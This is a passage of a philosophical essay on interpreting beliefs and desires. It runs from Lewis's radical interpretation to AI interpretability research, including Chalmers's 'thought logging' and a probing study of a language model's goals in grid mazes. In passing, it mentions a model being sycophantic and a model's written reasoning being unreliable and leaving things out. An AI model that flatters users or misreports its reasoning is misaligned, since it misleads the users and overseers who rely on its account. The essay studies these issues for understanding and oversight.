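If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the child has a 50% chance of being right on the first trial, 60% on the second and 68% on the third. Suppes counts this as a law about beliefs, since the children were learning things like what an isosceles triangle is. But the experimenters had already decided which concept the children were learning and which answers were correct. The law describes how quickly children learn a concept, but it doesn't help identify which concept a child has learned.

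Suppes is more persuasive about choices. Davidson had pointed out that a man who takes an apple instead of a pear may prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left. Suppes thinks this problem is not special to psychology. A physicist who thinks that a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes, and scientists have developed a theory of experimental design for this purpose. An experimenter can swap the fruit around, even when the subject is an animal that doesn't speak. The only accounts that experiments can't separate are those that agree about every possible experiment, which were the ones that troubled Quine.

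### Lewis: every physical fact about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, including the state of each particle in his body, his whole history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Lewis then asks what the man believes, wants and means. He wants to know how far the physical facts *determine* the mental ones, not how anyone could discover them.

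To get from one to the other, Lewis uses six principles, which he takes from our common-sense view of people.

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have believed and wanted if we had lived his life, mistakes included |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for moving as he does |
| Truthfulness | If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to say it only when one is, and expects the same of others |
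| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Davidson's interpreter relies heavily on the sentences a speaker accepts. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does, treating speech as just more behaviour, and only then to work out what his words mean.

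Lewis accepts that his six principles will leave some questions open. The meanings of Karl's sentences won't fix what each word refers to, as Quine's examples showed. Nobody fits the principles perfectly either. A compulsive thief, for example, has confused desires, and several compromises between the principles may describe them equally well. But Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could both fit *perfectly* and yet disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that the principles allow this, he says, that would only show that we had not yet found all the principles.

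No counterexample could refute a view held in this way, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Still, people often reason like this when they are sure of a result. Suppose a method can't rule out that Rosa wants to go on smoking, even though she keeps throwing her cigarettes away. Most of us would look for what the method has left out.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that the facts inside Karl may not be enough, even with the right principles, because we also have to look at others of his kind. In his example, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in a mass-produced model of calculator, but one calculator has a manufacturing defect that gives this state unusual effects. Lewis thinks the state still stores that number, because it does so in calculators of that model generally. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that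 is a desire for fame in other people, even if it works oddly in him. Lewis also says if several schemes of interpretation tie for best and conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent.

### Natural properties

Lewis later thought he had found a missing principle. Hilary Putnam had used permuted interpretations like the one for "Flop runs" to argue that almost any consistent theory comes out true on some interpretation, whatever the world is like. Putnam argued that adding a rule about how words must connect with things doesn't help, because the rule is more theory, and its words can be reinterpreted too.

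*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) shows that thoughts have the same problem, even if we know the causes and effects of every state in a person's head. Suppose two possibilities are exactly alike in everything Karl will ever see or do, but the places he never sees are ordinary in one and full of horrors in the other. Here are two accounts of his attitudes, with made-up numbers.

| | Probability (sensible account) | Value (sensible account) | Probability (perverse account) | Value (perverse account) |
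|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen places are ordinary | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −20 |
| Unseen places are horrible | 0.1 | −20 | 0.9 | 10 |

Both accounts give an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, since the perverse one only swaps the rows. Karl's choices depend on this total, so both accounts predict the same behaviour whatever evidence he gets. But on the perverse account, he is nearly certain that everything out of his sight is horrible and is glad that it is.

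Lewis concludes that an interpretation needs to do more than fit. He proposes that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them are more alike. For example, living a long time is a fairly natural property, but living a long time unless born on a Monday, and in that case living for an even number of weeks, is not. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it has people thinking about and wanting the more natural properties. Naturalness also helps us apply charity, because we need a standard for which things are alike before we can say that it is reasonable to expect unseen places to be like seen ones.

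He applies this to Kripke's puzzle about addition and the strange rule that gives 5 for larger numbers. The strange rule is less natural because it treats large numbers differently from small ones, so addition is the default interpretation. Someone could intend to follow the strange rule, but they would have to do something to show it, such as explicitly deciding to tease philosophers by using it from tomorrow.

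Lewis answers Putnam by locating the missing constraint outside Karl, in the things people think about. He thinks philosophers had been wrong to look for it in the thinker or in the causal chains between the thinker and the world.

### What a follower of Quine can reply

Lewis agrees with Quine that interpretation is indeterminate wherever the physical facts don't settle it. The two sides disagree about the principles Lewis adds, which are not physical facts about Karl. A follower of Quine can regard them as good advice for choosing a convenient interpretation. If another community preferred different principles, nothing in Karl would show which community was right.

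Lewis would answer that the principles are part of what we are asking about. On his view, for a state to be a desire for fame is just for the best interpretation to count it as one, and someone who scored interpretations by quite different rules would no longer be talking about desire. This is a reasonable reply, but it seems to make the principles true by virtue of what "belief" and "desire" mean, and Quine had denied that we can separate such truths from things that everyone firmly believes. Lewis anticipated this objection in 1974. He would have liked to call the principles true by definition, but said it was enough for his purposes that they are very deeply built into how we think.

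That does seem enough to dismiss the unseen horrors and the even number of weeks. Whether it helps with Quine's original example is less clear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1975 Lewis was suspicious of any supposed method for settling whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of brief stages in their lives. Lewis uses naturalness to explain why we refer to a cat called Bruce and not to the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him, since Bruce has a sharp physical boundary and the chunk doesn't. But a stage of a rabbit has the same outline as the rabbit has at that moment, so sharp boundaries don't favour either.

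### Keeping a log of a machine's thoughts

With a language model, researchers can examine the internal facts instead of imagining that they have them. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they explain what AI systems do by studying their internal workings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version of this research that is close to Lewis's problem. Researchers would work out a system's propositional attitudes from its computations, whereas Lewis started from the physical facts about Karl.

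Chalmers calls the long-term aim *thought logging*. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A better log would also give the system's reasons for each entry and the mechanism behind it. He wants the log to record whole propositions because a list of active concepts could be badly misleading. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The system's attitude to a proposition also matters, because believing there has been an earthquake is very different from trying to cause one.

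Chalmers expects this to take decades, and none of the current methods gets very far. Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called", so they had not changed anything as robust as a belief. Another method broke up the activity of one of Anthropic's Claude models into millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the features researchers could interpret seem to be concepts, and it isn't obvious that any are goals. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a model can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, just as Dennett's chess program could try to get its queen out early without representing that aim. A model's written reasoning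 is already in sentences, but it is unreliable and probably omits a good deal.

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small model that predicts from a network's activity whether some statement is true. For training, they need many examples for which they already know the answer. These are easy to get for statements about a piece on a game board, but much harder to get for goals, because researchers would already have to know what the system wanted.

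Another difficulty would remain even if we knew everything inside the system. Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes hold a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Many philosophers agree with him that when people there think about "water", they are thinking about that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. If so, anyone keeping a thought log also needs to know about the system's surroundings. Chalmers suggests that for most purposes the log could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

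Nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes most theories as appealing to the information a state carries, which depends on what normally causes it, or to its use, which depends on what it causes. A successful probe gives evidence about the information a state carries, but to get evidence about its use, researchers have to change the state and see what the system does differently.

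### Reading a map out of a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Like Rajcic and Søgaard, they doubted that behaviour alone can show how goal-directed a system is. They gave the model a text picture of a square grid with walls, with its position marked A and a goal marked G, and asked for one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like.

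They recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason and again just before it gave its move. Then they trained a probe to predict from this activity and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. By applying the probe to every square, they could draw the map that the probe found in the model.

The map was right for about 70% of squares. The probe tended to mark several squares around the true goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares away, even on the largest grids. The map was less accurate for walls. A simpler probe had a much lower overall accuracy of 39%, so it is harder to know how much of the map was in the model and how much the larger probe constructed. In one comparison, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned, perhaps because the model no longer needed the map after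 choosing a move.

They also used a second kind of probe to try to read plans from the model's activity. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity after reasoning. For all of the next five moves, the best result was 7.3%, from activity before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right only 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because sensible paths seldom double back. And since the model chose each move afresh, a probe could predict several moves from activity that encoded only the goal's direction, such as up and to the right, even if the model had no plan.

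The most interesting result is that 57.9% of the agent's bad moves would have been good ones on the map that Arghal and colleagues had read from the model. For example, if the goal is straight above the agent, moving left is a bad move, but it would be a good one if the agent took the goal to be up and to the left. They conclude that many of the agent's errors came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of interest in the goal. We explained Anna's search for her keys in the wrong drawer in the same way, but there we guessed at the false belief, whereas here researchers looked for it inside the agent.

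The researchers don't say how high this figure would be by chance, so it needs some caution. There are only four moves, and on an open grid two of them are often equally good. The share of excusable mistakes was highest on fairly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%. The decoded map also didn't predict the model's moves better than the real grid did. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were best on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. We would expect the opposite if the decoded map accurately recorded what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues point out that using only the single most likely position for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

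Changing the model's activity gave weaker results than reading it. Replacing the activity in one layer of the network at a time with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once did change the move, but that is close to showing the model a different grid, and any system that responds to the grid would then move differently. So the map is evidence of what information the model had, but much less clearly evidence of what information it used.

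### One network, several explanations

A probe can only sort a model's activity into the categories its trainers chose. Arghal and colleagues trained theirs to identify "goal" squares, which in every grid were the squares marked G. If they had called them "letter G" squares, they would have trained exactly the same probe. Its success therefore shows that one can tell from the model's activity where the G is, but it doesn't settle whether the model is trying to get there. Likewise, a probe trained on the original CoinRun levels couldn't have distinguished the coin from the right-hand end.

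Even someone who knew how every part of a network worked could describe it in more than one way. For example, a switch might give a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the switch favours either description. What it is connected to might, for instance if a low voltage at one input always meant that a door was open. This is why Chalmers allows the interpreter facts about a system's surroundings.

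Networks can also contain more than one mechanism for the same job. Suppose information about the goal reaches a network's output by two routes, either of which would be enough. One researcher disables everything except the first route, sees that the network still moves correctly, and reports having found the mechanism. Another does the same with the second route. Disabling the routes separately and then together would show that there are two, so a better explanation would mention both. But there may be no answer as to which route produced a particular move, just as there may be none for a man who has both the wages and the plot in mind all morning.

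### What looking inside can decide

Internal evidence is most useful when rival accounts describe different processes. An agent that turns left at a junction may be working out a route to its goal, or it may have a stored response to that layout. If we can test it only on layouts it has met, its behaviour may not show which. But suppose researchers find where the network stores the goal's position and change only that. An agent that works out its route should then head for the new position, wherever that is. A stored response to the layout gives no reason to expect this. Chalmers describes a similar experiment on a network that plays the board game Othello. When researchers changed its internal record of one piece from black to white, it made moves that suited a white piece, which is better evidence than a probe alone could give.

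Looking inside could also narrow down the accounts of someone like Rosa. If researchers found a single stored goal that a system used in thousands of situations, they would have little reason to accept the perfect-planner account, which gives the system a separate desire for each thing it does. But no measurement would count against the reversed account, because it describes the same numbers with the signs changed, much like reading low voltage as "true". We need principles like Lewis's to reject it.

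Some contents go together in every ordinary task, but inventive researchers can design tests that separate some of them. Arghal and colleagues added a useless key to some of their grids, and the model made a detour to pick it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. They could also draw a grid where reaching the G doesn't end the task, and see whether the model still heads for it. But no grid will show whether the model is pursuing the square marked G or that square's undetached parts. No probe will either, because the two would have the same labels in every example.
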